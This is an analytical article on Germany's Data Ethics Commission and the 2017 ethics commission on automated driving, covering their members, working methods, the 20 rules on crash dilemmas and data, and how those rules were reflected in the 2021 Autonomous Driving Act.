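# Germany's Data Ethics Commission and the 2017 Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving

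## How German governments use ethics commissions, and how these two were set up

In German federal politics, an ethics commission is a temporary group of experts that advises ministers on a morally contested technology, usually before parliament passes a law on it. Two such commissions dealt with digital technology between 2016 and 2019. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (the driving commission) worked from September 2016 to June 2017 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, and drew up 20 rules for self-driving vehicles. The Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) began work in September 2018 and gave the federal government 75 recommendations on data and algorithms in October 2019.

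### What such a commission can do

The ministers who appoint a commission have most of their influence at the start, when they pick the members, phrase the task and set a deadline that limits how deep the work can go. After that, the experts are meant to work independently. The Federal Ministry of the Interior's web page *Data Ethics Commission* describes an independent body acting "on its own authority", with a secretariat run by the interior and justice ministries. The driving commission likewise stated that it had worked independently and freely, although it held its plenary meetings in the transport ministry's building.

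Hansen (2019), the data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein and a member of the Data Ethics Commission, wrote in *Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* that there had been no concrete interference from outside. A member's account of her own commission's independence is not strong evidence by itself, but the way the commission handled its task is consistent with it. The government had asked about artificial intelligence as a separate topic. The commission replied that AI is only one kind of algorithmic system and shares most of its ethical and legal problems with the others, and it wrote its recommendations for algorithmic systems in general.

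The commissions' findings are not binding. In August 2017 the federal government sent the driving commission's report to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, along with its own plan for acting on it (Bundesregierung 2017). Parliament remained free to do something else or nothing. In FIfF-Kommunikation's *Wer verantwortet Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2020), Hansen pointed out that the Data Ethics Commission had not drafted any bills, although some people had assumed it had, and that some of its recommendations fell outside federal powers and would be a matter for the German states or the European Commission.

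At the launch of the Data Ethics Commission, Interior Minister Horst Seehofer explained why the government wanted expert advice. According to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission goes to work* (2018), he cited Blaise Pascal's view that all good principles already exist and people need only apply them, then added that some cases are hard enough to need experts to do so. The governing parties had given a more practical reason in their 2018 coalition agreement, which promised the commission. They wrote that settling questions of data ethics could speed up digital development and help overcome social conflicts over data policy.

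Government ethics commissions differ from parliamentary inquiry commissions (*Enquete-Kommissionen*), and in 2018 Germany was setting up one of each. The Bundestag creates an inquiry commission by its own vote, and members of parliament sit on it beside outside experts. The CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), the Bavarian Christian Social Union's members of the Bundestag, published the plan for an inquiry commission on AI, in which the governing parties' parliamentary groups would table a motion in June and seek a vote before the summer recess. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the Christian Democratic member of parliament Schön presented the two commissions as separate undertakings. Parliamentarians and experts would work out proposals together in the inquiry commission, while the Data Ethics Commission would advise the government on ethical guidelines and options for regulation. No member of the Bundestag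 sat on either the driving commission or the Data Ethics Commission.

Unlike the two commissions, the German Ethics Council is permanent and rests on a 2007 statute. The rules of procedure of the German Ethics Council (2025) have sections on its members' independence, its work programme and its cooperation with parliament and government. The council can return to a subject over several years. Before *Humans and Machines* (2023), its opinion on AI, it had published on big data in health care in 2017 and on robots in nursing care in 2020. The 2023 opinion also answered a request that the president of the Bundestag had made in October 2020, almost two and a half years earlier. A minister who wants guidance within a year therefore has a reason to appoint a separate group. The driving commission did, however, hear the council's chairman at the time, the theologian Peter Dabrock, as an expert.

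### Two earlier commissions

German governments were using ethics commissions before they faced digital questions. In 1984 the federal ministers for research and for justice convened a working group on in-vitro fertilisation, genome analysis and gene therapy. Its chairman was Ernst Benda, president of the Federal Constitutional Court until 1983. The group reported in 1985, and parliament passed the Embryo Protection Act in December 1990. Among other things, the act made it a crime to fertilise a human egg for any purpose other than pregnancy. Di Fabio's appointment in 2016 again put a former constitutional judge in charge of questions about a new technology, which suggests that ministers wanted an answer that would stand up under the German constitution.

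The commission on a safe energy supply moved much faster. Chancellor Angela Merkel appointed it in the spring of 2011, after the reactor accident at Fukushima, with the former environment minister Klaus Töpfer and the research administrator Matthias Kleiner as chairmen. It took about eight weeks to conclude that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade. A month later the Bundestag amended the Atomic Energy Act and set the end of 2022 as the final date. The government had already ordered the oldest reactors off the grid in March, before the commission existed. In its report, the commission publicly justified a policy change that was already under way and gave it a timetable.

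### Mandates and members

Transport Minister Alexander Dobrindt alone appointed the driving commission. It first met on 30 September 2016, to develop "the necessary ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving". Much of the public interest concerned accidents. According to the Science Media Center's *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2016), a briefing for journalists from the day of that meeting, one aim was to clarify how automated vehicles should behave in a crash, possibly with guidelines for programmers.

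Which vehicles the commission had in mind depends on a scale that engineers use for automation. At Level 0 the human does everything. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the system asks. The commission concentrated on the two levels above these, which its report in English, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), defines as follows (BMVI was the transport ministry's abbreviation):

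- At Level 4 the driver can hand over the complete driving task in defined use cases. The definition covers the type of road, the speed range and the surrounding conditions, so a system might qualify on a motorway in dry weather and nowhere else.
- At Level 5 the vehicle drives itself on all types of road, at all speeds and in all environments.

The federal government's German paper calls Level 4 "full automation", a phrase that English usage often reserves for Level 5, so the labels can mislead readers who move between the two languages. Neither level was on the market when the commission wrote its rules. The commission said it was working with assumptions about technology that was not yet available, or not sufficiently so, in a commercially viable form.

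The Data Ethics Commission had a far wider remit. The federal government as a whole appointed it on 18 July 2018, with the interior and justice ministries in the lead. In June those two ministries had already issued a list of questions under three headings: prediction and decision-making by algorithm, artificial intelligence, and data. The government gave the commission one year to answer them. Shortly after the commission finished, the federal data protection commissioner said in a speech that the questions would have supplied enough work for five to ten years (Kelber 2019, *Alle meine Daten*).

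The table sorts the members by the office or chair they held. Several would fit in more than one row.

| | Driving commission | Data Ethics Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed it | Transport minister | Federal government; interior and justice ministries in the lead |
| Chair | Udo Di Fabio | Two co-spokespersons: Christiane Woopen (medical ethics) and Christiane Wendehorst (civil law) |
| Members | 14 | 16 |
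| Law | 4: three law professors, including the chair, and a former federal public prosecutor | 5 law professors, including Wendehorst |
| Philosophy and ethics | 2 | 2, including Woopen |
| Theology and church | 1: Anton Losinger, auxiliary bishop of Augsburg | 1: Johanna Haberer, professor of Christian media studies |
| Technology, computing and data science | 3 | 3 |
| Business | 2: a Daimler board member and the head of research and development at VW | 1: the president of the Federation of German Industries |
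| Consumers and motorists | 2: the head of the consumer federation and the president of the motorists' club ADAC | 1: the head of the consumer federation |
| Data protection authorities | none | 2: one federal, one state |
| European Commission | none | 1 |
| On both | Dirk Heckmann, Klaus Müller | Dirk Heckmann, Klaus Müller |

The two commissions differed most in their business members. Renata Jungo Brüngger of Daimler and Ulrich Eichhorn of VW were full members of the driving commission, which was writing rules for their own companies' future products. They brought engineering and legal knowledge that the professors lacked, and their membership also gave two manufacturers a direct say in the wording. Nobody on the Data Ethics Commission came from a large internet company. The industry federation represented industry as a whole, and the commission's one entrepreneur, Christin Schäfer, ran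 a small data science firm.

Both commissions had few ethicists. Hansen acknowledged in her article in FIfF-Kommunikation that only a few members of the Data Ethics Commission had thorough training in ethics, and that more had a legal background than came from any other discipline. She thought this fit the commission's task of advising on regulation. She was more concerned that few members worked mainly on information technology. Lawyers and computer scientists use the same words for different things, so misunderstandings were, as she put it, built in.

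Three of the Data Ethics Commission's 16 seats belonged to institutions rather than individuals: the consumer federation, the industry federation and the office of the federal data protection commissioner. Each could send different people as needed. Ulrich Kelber joined this way in January 2019, when he succeeded Andrea Voßhoff as federal commissioner. No such arrangement appears in the driving commission's report.

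### How they worked

The driving commission had five working groups, each led by one of its members. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, led the group on unavoidable harm, which dealt with the crash cases. Heckmann's group covered the data that vehicles generate. Armin Grunwald, who assesses technologies for the Bundestag, led the group on interaction between humans and machines, and the philosopher Matthias Lutz-Bachmann led the one on questions beyond road traffic. Henning Kagermann, president of the national academy of engineering, led the group on software and infrastructure.

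The full commission met only five times. At a separate session in January 2017, it questioned nine outside experts, who each opened with a short talk. Julian Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher and former minister of state, spoke on dilemma situations, in which a vehicle must cause one of two evils that cannot be weighed against each other. Three of the nine experts worked for federal bodies, including a director-general of the transport ministry, and another was the technical director of the carmakers' association. On another day, the members went out in experimental vehicles from several manufacturers. The process took about nine months, and the commission's account of it includes no public events.

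Members of the Data Ethics Commission met for at least two days every month. From September 2018 to September 2019 that comes to at least 26 days, not counting the extra time at a retreat in July 2019, where they argued over draft recommendations. The driving commission held five plenary meetings. Much of its work must have happened in working groups, but the Data Ethics Commission clearly spent more time meeting as a full group. Kelber recalled that its sessions ran late into the evening towards the end. The members did this work unpaid, alongside their jobs.

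The commission's ordinary meetings were closed, but it also held public events. In February 2019 it organised a conference on self-determination in the age of AI, and in May it held a round table at the interior ministry. Experts from Germany and abroad met interested members of the public there, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission holds public round table* (2019). The commission also invited specialists to some of its closed sessions and exchanged views with other bodies, including the new parliamentary inquiry commission on AI.

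Hansen gives the most informative account of how 16 people from such different backgrounds reached agreement. The members mostly agreed on general principles but disagreed once they looked at details, so they chose common themes and worked through concrete scenarios, which gave them a shared basis for the recommendations. They revised the wording until, as Hansen put it on her slides, it was sufficiently okay for everyone. Not every member had to think every subject through to the end. The members approved the report unanimously. Kelber also described competing pleas for freedom of medical research and for the protection of patients' data, and a general readiness to compromise. Unanimity gives a report political weight, but readers cannot tell which recommendations everyone wanted and which some members merely accepted.

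The co-spokespersons handed over the Data Ethics Commission's Opinion on 23 October 2019. The University of Cologne's *The Data Ethics Commission presents its Opinion to the German Federal Government* names Christine Lambrecht as the justice minister who received it. Katarina Barley, who had welcomed the members a year earlier, had since left the office.

### Was the first commission a model for the second?

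The official texts on the founding of the Data Ethics Commission in 2018 do not connect it to Di Fabio's 2017 driving commission. Neither the passage in the coalition agreement nor the launch statements by Seehofer, Barley and the two co-spokespersons refer to the earlier group. Schön mentions people's fear that a self-driving car could decide over life and death, but she traces the Data Ethics Commission to the coalition agreement, as Hansen does. The government may still have liked the driving commission's work and ordered a larger version, since the same parties governed in both years and both mandates called for ethical guidelines from a mixed panel on a short deadline.

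*Neue Intelligenz, neue Ethik?*, by Stubbe, Wessels and Zinke, lists the driving commission of 2016 and the then planned commission on digital questions among several signs that politicians were taking up the ethics of AI. It does not derive either commission from the other. The other signs it lists include a European Parliament resolution on robotics and the work of the German Ethics Council.

The shared members are weaker evidence than they seem. Klaus Müller sat on the Data Ethics Commission because he headed the consumer federation, which had a seat. Any government wanting a consumer voice would probably have chosen him. Ministries and parliament also consulted a wider pool of people on such matters. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Big Data und Gesundheit*, Bishop Losinger of the driving commission and Woopen of the Data Ethics Commission had served together until 2016 in the Ethics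 Council's working group on big data and health.

Dirk Heckmann is the more interesting case because he did not hold one of the three institutional seats and worked on much the same question in both commissions. In the driving commission he led the work on who may use the data a car produces, and two years later he was helping to answer that question for data in general. Some experience therefore probably passed from the first commission to the second through him. It remains unproven that any minister used the first as a model, and the evidence shows at most that the two commissions were similar and had two members in common.

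## The 2017 rules for automated driving and the reasoning behind them

Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the driving commission's report in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). The 20 rules fill four pages of the report. In the longer discussion that follows, the members explain some of the rules, say little about others, and acknowledge where they could not agree.

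### Licensing, liability and control

The first three rules cover allowing automated cars on the road. Rule 1 makes safety for all road users the technology's main purpose, ahead of greater mobility. Under rule 2, authorities may license a system only if it is expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. Rule 3 makes the state responsible for licensing and monitoring. Under the same rule, the accidents that will still happen are no reason to keep the cars off the road if the overall balance is positive.

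The commission did not settle how much safer than a human driver a system has to be. In BMVI's English edition of the report, the members ask what statistical margin society would accept and how anyone could establish it reliably, but they answer neither question. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), written by the European Commission's expert group on driverless mobility, explains why the measurement is hard. Because serious crashes are rare and automated cars are few, collecting conclusive statistics on deaths and injuries could take decades. Simple comparisons can also mislead, because people mostly used the automated functions of the time on motorways, where crashes are less common anyway. Rule 2 requires only that a system "promises" a reduction in harm, so a licensing authority would in practice have to rely on a forecast.

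Rules 4 and 6 concern the balance between safety and freedom. The commission held that society may have a moral duty to introduce automated driving if it can prevent harm, but considered a legal obligation to use it ethically questionable. The members argued that adults are free to make objectively unreasonable choices, such as driving more aggressively, and wrote that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom." They also criticized the idea of a car that will not start because its driver has skipped a rest break, and compared it with a care robot that forces patients to take their medicine instead of laying it out for them. The comparison is weak because patients who refuse medicine mostly endanger themselves, while tired drivers also endanger other people on the road.

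Rule 10 moves accountability from motorists to the manufacturers and operators of automated driving systems, and to the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. Rule 11 applies ordinary product liability to these systems and obliges companies to keep monitoring and improving them after delivery. The commission used airbags to explain the limits of this liability. If an airbag inflates by mistake and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to reduce the risk. The same would hold for collision-avoidance systems, so manufacturers could sell them even though the commission classed every death they cause as a wrong.

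Rules 16, 17 and 19 are about who is driving. It must be clear at every moment whether the human or the system has control, and the vehicle should log each handover. Manufacturers must design their systems so that drivers almost never have to take over suddenly. In an emergency, the car must reach a safe condition without human help. A simulator study that Bonnefon and colleagues cite supports the commission's caution about sudden handovers. When the system failed just before a curve and participants had two seconds to react, none of them kept the car on the road.

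Rule 18 allows a car to keep learning while in use only if this makes driving safer and the system meets the safety requirements. The commission distinguished such self-learning systems from those that manufacturers train during development. Self-learning cars would gradually diverge from one another, which makes it hard to say what an authority has licensed. The members wanted to keep self-learning away from safety-critical functions for the time being, but could imagine it in a system that adapts to its driver's style.

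Rule 15 leaves decisions about vehicle data to the car's keeper and users. They can decide freely only if refusing is a practical option, so the commission called for action before companies' access to the data became an accepted fact, as it had with search engines and social networks. It also wanted new cars to leave the factory with privacy-friendly settings. The commission considered central control of all traffic questionable unless it can safely rule out total surveillance (rule 13), and automated driving acceptable only if attacks could not lastingly destroy people's confidence in road transport (rule 14). The public should be able to see how companies program the cars, and an independent body should review the programming guidelines (rule 12). Learner drivers should practise using the systems (rule 20).

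### People before animals and property

Under Rule 5, manufacturers should design cars so that critical situations do not arise, for example by limiting the cars to controllable roads or improving their brakes. If such a situation arises anyway, Rule 7 says cars must be programmed to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Where no person is at risk, the commission wanted protecting highly developed animals to take priority over preventing simple property damage, because such animals can suffer.

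Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, thought it would be hard to find anyone who disagreed with rule 7. But the commission itself had raised the objection that a collision with a road tanker could cause an oil spill, and that damage to some installations could bring down a large city's power grid. People might then be harmed because the car had spared someone else. The commission conceded that nobody can consistently minimise injuries without estimating such consequences. It kept the rule because engineers could implement it and because it offered the greatest potential for reducing accidents in most cases.

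This is a good defence of rule 7 as a default for cars that cannot predict the results of a crash, but it does not support the commission's stronger statement, elsewhere in the discussion, that people "always" come before property. The rule itself is narrower because it requires property damage only where this can prevent personal injury, and hitting a tanker may not prevent any. If sensors improve, manufacturers could treat a tanker as a danger to people without any change to the rule.

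### The hillside road and the hijacked plane

As an example of a dilemma, the commission described a hillside road with several children playing on it. A human driver could go over the cliff and die, or continue towards the children and risk killing them. In a highly automated car, a programmer or a self-learning machine would have to make that choice. The commission objected that even if programmers chose correctly, they would be deciding about another person's death in general terms, without any feel for the actual situation. The people in the car would no longer decide for themselves what to do in a matter of life and death. A state that prescribed the programming would also be imposing its idea of the right moral answer on its citizens.

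The rules do not give a clear answer to the hillside case. The commission wrote that car users have no duty to sacrifice their lives for others, which favours the driver. But rule 9 forbids people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing those who do not, and the children probably count as uninvolved.

Rule 8 starts from the legal position of a human driver. Someone who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably, because a court can look back at the circumstances and excuse the act. Programmers have no particular case to look at, so the commission concluded that nobody could turn such verdicts into general instructions, or program a choice between one life and another in an ethically unquestionable way. It suggested that an independent public agency collect the lessons from accidents.

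The commission then had to deal with a constitutional precedent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and an incident in January 2003 in which an armed man circled over Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked aircraft, parliament passed the Aviation Security Act of 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the defence minister to order the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the provision void because the federation lacked the power to enact it and because it violated the right to life and human dignity where innocent people were on board. The judges held that every human life has equal value, that human dignity does not depend on how long a person can still expect to live, and that the state may not turn anyone into a mere object. They had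 no such objection to shooting down an unmanned aircraft or one that carried only the attackers.

The driving commission read the judgment as a ban on sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims. It acknowledged that constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute this position but said lawmakers should observe it. This raised the question of whether software that keeps casualties low would break the ban.

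### Victims whom nobody can yet identify

The commission thought that such software could be compatible with the judgment. Its argument has four steps:

1. When programmers write the software, nobody knows who will be in a future accident. In the hijacked plane, the passengers are already there.
2. General programming to reduce casualties can lower the risk that road users face.
3. If it lowers the risk for every road user in equal measure, it is in everyone's interest at the time of programming, including the people who will later die because of it.
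4. The programming therefore need not breach the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, the German constitution.

The members compared this to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few of the people who receive it, and nobody knows beforehand who they will be. They argued that vaccination is still in everyone's interest because it lowers the general risk of infection.

The analogy works as long as chance decides who is harmed. But road users often know which group they belong to, and software can move risk from one group to another. Suppose, for illustration, that there are equal numbers of car occupants and cyclists, and each person's risk of dying in traffic is 4 in 100,000 a year. Manufacturers can choose between two crash programs.

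| Invented example: yearly deaths per 100,000 | Today | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Cyclists | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 2.75 |

With a million people in each group, 80 people die every year today, while 60 would die under program A and 55 under program B. Both programs have a positive balance of risks, and B saves five more lives a year than A. But under B, 50 cyclists die every year instead of 40. Cyclists would have good reason to reject B before any accident happened, so the third step of the argument fails for them, and only program A meets the commission's condition.

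The phrase "in equal measure" may be too strict if read literally. A third program might lower the risk to 1 for car occupants and 3.5 for cyclists. Everyone would be safer than today and the average would fall to 2.25, yet the two groups would not benefit equally. The commission did not discuss such a case, but its underlying reason, that the programming should be in everyone's interest, seems to allow it.

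### Fewer injuries without offsetting

The commission refused to conclude from this argument that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It rejected offsetting victims against one another, even in an emergency, and called any killing or serious injury by an autonomous vehicle wrong without exception. Rule 9 reflects both positions. It bans offsetting and any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

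Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist and member of the commission, defended this combination in the Technical University of Munich interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. He said the members had concluded after long debate that reducing the number of casualties can be justified. Asked whether this contradicted the 2006 judgment, he replied that the plane contains real, identifiable people, whereas a car's programmers do not know or classify the victims beforehand. Nobody may decide to bring about an individual's death, and in Lütge's view general programming does not do so. According to the federal government's summary, programming to reduce casualties could be acceptable only if it respects the bans on offsetting, on personal distinctions and on sacrificing uninvolved people.

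Lütge's distinction fits much of what crash software can do. A car that brakes earlier or keeps a greater distance lowers the risk for people whom nobody has singled out. The distinction is less convincing in the last second before a crash. If a car cannot stop and there are three people in front of it and one on the pavement, the possible victims are particular people, even if nobody knows their names. An instruction to minimise casualties would send the car towards the person on the pavement, and for that person the result is the same as the offsetting that rule 9 forbids. The rule is therefore consistent only if the permission to reduce injuries does not include redirecting the car at someone who was safe.

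The members did not reach full consensus on what should happen when several people are already in immediate danger and the only aim left is to save as many as possible. Requiring the course of action that kills the fewest people seemed reasonable to them, but they recommended further study. The disagreement is understandable because this case is hard to separate from offsetting victims against one another, which the rules forbid. Whether someone was already in danger or was an uninvolved bystander can depend on where the car would have gone if nobody had programmed it to swerve.

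### Kirchmair on trolley cases

Kirchmair, a legal scholar at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, thought the commission's explanation of rule 9 was confused and mixed up several debates. The commission had written that lawyers already knew dilemma situations as the "trolley problem", and cited a 1951 article by the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel. In Welzel's case, a runaway freight car is heading for a full passenger train, and a railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel asked whether the official was culpable.

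The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson told similar stories for a different purpose. They took for granted which action was right in each case and tried to explain why people judge nearly identical cases differently. Most people accept diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. Neither debate was about what the law should prescribe in advance for every car.

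Kirchmair is right that the label is mistaken, but this does little to weaken the rules. As Kirchmair acknowledges, Rule 8 already distinguishes a court's verdict on one driver from general programming. The commission also said that its argument for reducing casualties differed from the trolley dilemma because nobody can yet identify the victims.

Kirchmair's objection to the comparison with the hijacked plane is more serious. Shooting down the plane means almost certain death for the passengers, while crash software usually compares probabilities of avoiding harm. A car might soon be able to count the people in two groups, but predicting who would survive a collision is much harder. Kirchmair therefore argued that lawmakers could justify a preference for the larger group if they fixed it in advance for all road users. One could imagine road users choosing the rule without knowing which group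 they would later be in. Kirchmair warned that manufacturers will decide if lawmakers don't.

This is close to the commission's argument about unidentified victims and has the same weakness. People who did not know whether they would be cyclists or car occupants might choose program B for its lower average risk, although actual cyclists would be worse off than today. Kirchmair assumes that road users face similar risks. If they do not, the argument still needs something like the commission's condition on how risk is distributed.

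Public opinion partly supports Kirchmair. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey of more than two million people, most participants wanted self-driving cars to save the larger group. They also favoured some kinds of people over others, which rule 9 prohibits. Kirchmair therefore treats such surveys as a reason to question the strict German position, but not as enough to settle the matter.

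### The European expert group's approach

The European Commission's expert group started work in June 2019 and reported a year later, also with 20 recommendations. Its chairman, Jean-François Bonnefon, was a social psychologist known for research on these dilemmas, but the group gave them little attention. Santoni de Sio (2021), the group's rapporteur, describes in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* how researchers had begun to turn from trolley cases to broader and arguably more urgent questions of risk, justice and responsibility.

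In their first recommendation, Bonnefon and colleagues say that automated cars should not increase physical harm overall, and that no category of road user should face more risk from them than from conventional driving. This applies to every new model and update, so a manufacturer cannot make up for a dangerous model with a safe one. In the invented example, program B fails this test too, because it makes cyclists less safe than they are today. The program with risks of 1 and 3.5 passes.

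The group also wanted to correct existing inequalities. If cyclists suffer more harm than their share of road use would predict, authorities may require cars to slow down near them or give them more room, as long as total harm to other road users does not rise. Taken literally, the driving commission's condition would prevent this, because cyclists would benefit more than others. Yet the European recommendation better fits the aim of the commission's own rule 5, under which cars should pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

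The group argued that it may be impossible to say when ordinary risk management ends and a dilemma begins. It considered a car's behaviour in a crash acceptable by default if the car had followed the group's ethical and legal principles, including those on risk distribution, throughout the events leading up to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action could have prevented the dilemma. Like the German members, the group thought it might be impermissible to let a car actively choose a particular person to hit.

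Once they have enough accident data, researchers and authorities can check a rule about risk per category of road user against it, which they cannot easily do with a ban on offsetting. But the European group did not say what a car should do with three people ahead and one on the pavement. Whoever writes the software still needs a concrete answer, which is why Kirchmair criticised the German rules for lacking one.

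## How the driving rules were taken up in law

The first German law on automated driving took effect on 21 June 2017, the day after Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the driving commission's report. The Bundestag had passed the law in March, so it cannot have come from the report. It added sections 1a and 1b to the Road Traffic Act. These allowed driving at Level 3, as well as Level 4 functions in cars that still had a driver. According to the Bundestag's research service, driving at Level 3 had been unlawful or at least legally doubtful until shortly before the law took effect.

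The 2017 law also required these cars to record when control passes between driver and system. Rule 16 contains the same requirement. The bill was public while the commission was still meeting, so the members may have taken the idea from it.

Manufacturers were slow to use their new freedom. In a later report to the Bundestag, the government said that Germany had not yet registered any cars with these functions, and that it knew of no applications for approval. The Federal Motor Transport Authority, which licenses vehicle types, approved a Level 3 system from Mercedes in December 2021.

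### The action plan of August 2017

The Bundesregierung responded to the commission in August 2017 with a plan of seven points:

1. Keep reviewing road traffic law and change it where necessary.
2. Balance the data needed for safety against people's control over their data, on the assumption that drivers decide who receives it.
3. Prevent total surveillance and tampering, and give a catalogue of traffic scenarios to a neutral body that would turn it into general requirements.
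4. Continue research on dilemma situations and prepare for a public institution to accompany it.
5. Inform the public, and force nobody to use automated cars.
6. Work towards international standards.
7. Create a legal framework that makes the principles for unavoidable accidents binding on whoever programs the cars.

Under the seventh point, the government named three principles. Cars should avoid such situations as far as possible, preventing injury to people always takes priority over preventing damage to property, and nobody may classify people by personal characteristics. It left out the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people, although it had summarised both earlier in the same document.

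The accident clauses that parliament passed four years later follow the same three principles. The government therefore seems to have chosen them within ten weeks of the report, long before parliament saw a bill. The government had a good reason to leave the number of victims to further research, since the commission itself had not finished discussing it. That reason does not explain why the government also left out the two bans, which the commission had stated without reservation.

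### How the Autonomous Driving Act works

The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), reached parliament on 9 March 2021. A Bundestag committee recommended an amended version with the votes of the CDU/CSU, SPD and FDP. The Act took effect in July, almost unchanged from the draft, according to Kirchmair. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr set out the details in a decree of 24 June 2022, the *Verordnung zur Genehmigung und zum Betrieb von Kraftfahrzeugen mit autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022).

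The Act covers driverless vehicles at Level 4 but not Level 5. The government had in mind shuttle buses, deliveries and trips between medical centres and care homes, and assumed that private individuals would not own such vehicles in the foreseeable future. A vehicle needs the required equipment, a permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority and an ordinary registration. It may operate only in an area approved by the responsible authority, usually a state one. The government's explanatory memorandum to the bill mentions unguarded level crossings as places that might not qualify. Restricting vehicles to approved areas fits rule 5, which recommended limiting cars to controllable roads. This restriction probably prevents more dilemma situations than any instruction about crashes, because a shuttle on a known route can usually brake in time.

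If the vehicle cannot continue, it must enter a "minimal-risk state". *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) quotes the final wording, which defines this as stopping in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. A technical fault, reaching the edge of the approved area or losing the radio link can trigger the stop. In the bill, the purpose of the stop was to protect other road users and third parties, and Parliament added the vehicle's occupants.

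A human "technical supervisor" can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre. For example, if the car can pass an obstacle only by crossing a solid line, it stops and proposes a way round. If the supervisor checks the data and agrees, the car carries out the manoeuvre itself. The car must not carry out an order that would endanger people, and must go into the minimal-risk state instead. Supervisors do not have to watch constantly, and one person may be responsible for several vehicles.

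The government based the supervisor requirement on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, not on the commission's rules. It explained in the memorandum that the convention, as a United Nations forum had interpreted it in 2018, permits driverless cars if a person inside or outside can deactivate them. The supervisor does not help in a crash, because the vehicle must deal with sudden disturbances on its own while driving. In the commission's example of children on a hillside road, the decision would therefore still lie with the programmers.

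### The accident clauses

The commission's influence is clearest in section 1e(2), number 2, which requires an accident-avoidance system that

- is designed to avoid and reduce harm;
- takes account of the importance of different legal interests if harm to one or another is unavoidable, with human life having the highest priority;
- gives no further weight to personal characteristics if danger to one human life or another is unavoidable.

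The government wrote in the memorandum that this provision was meant to reflect the commission's essential finding on dilemma situations. It cited rule 7 by number and repeated rule 9's examples of personal features. It argued that a general rule was more suitable than a list of particular dilemmas because any list would have gaps.

The table compares the commission's rules with the Act and the decree, using the bill's wording for the duties on data, liability and security. Rules 1 and 4 state general aims. Neither the Act nor the decree covers central traffic control (rule 13) or driver training (rule 20).

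| Commission's rule | Act and decree | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2: less harm than human drivers cause | No considerable danger to life and limb beyond the usual risk of local traffic | Weakened |
| 3: public licensing and monitoring | Vehicle permits, approval of operating areas, market surveillance | Adopted |
| 5: prevent critical situations, for example by limiting where cars drive | Approved operating areas only | Adopted |
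| 6: no legal duty to use automated cars | No such duty | Adopted |
| 7: people before animals and property | Human life has the highest priority | Adopted in more general terms |
| 8: independent agency to learn from accidents | Licensing authority collects data and may pass it to researchers | No agency |
| 9: no distinction by personal features | Same ban | Adopted |
| 9: no offsetting of victims, but programming for fewer injuries may be justifiable | No explicit rule | Left open |
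| 9: no sacrifice of uninvolved people | People outside the car may not rank below its occupants | Partly adopted |
| 10, 11: responsibility moves to manufacturers and operators | New duties for manufacturers; the keeper remains liable | Partly adopted |
| 12: public, independently reviewed programming guidelines | Authority may demand access to software; no duty to publish guidelines | Mostly dropped |
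| 14: protection against attacks | Manufacturers must prove that the vehicle is secure | Adopted |
| 15: keepers and users decide about vehicle data | Keepers must store data and give it to authorities on request | Weakened |
| 16, 17: clear control, no sudden handover | No driver; the car must alert the supervisor in good time | Adapted |
| 18: scenario catalogue held by a neutral body | Manufacturers supply their own test scenarios | Weakened |
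| 19: safe state without human help | Minimal-risk state | Adopted |

Kirchmair considers rule 2 directly implemented in the requirement to avoid and reduce harm. That seems too generous, since the requirement concerns the design of the accident-avoidance system, while rule 2 concerns the car's overall record compared with that of human drivers. A closer equivalent is the decree's test for operating areas, under which an area is suitable if the vehicle does not considerably endanger people beyond the general risk of the usual traffic there. A car exactly as dangerous as local drivers would pass this test but fail rule 2. The decree's condition for the vehicle permit is stricter, since operation may not endanger life and limb at all. No car could meet that condition if it were taken literally, so in practice the authority has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

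Rule 7 became more flexible in law. Under the decree, the car must detect people, animals and objects, predict how they will move and weigh the risks to all the legal interests affected. This could help with the case of the road tanker that worried the commission. But the Act gives the highest priority only to human life and, unlike rule 7, does not explicitly require a car to accept property damage to prevent a non-fatal injury. The memorandum's reference to rule 7 supports reading the Act as requiring this.

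### Occupants, bystanders and numbers

The decree contains one accident rule that the Act does not. If a car could protect its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not give those people less protection than the occupants. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule", after a company official's controversial remarks about protecting the people in the car first.

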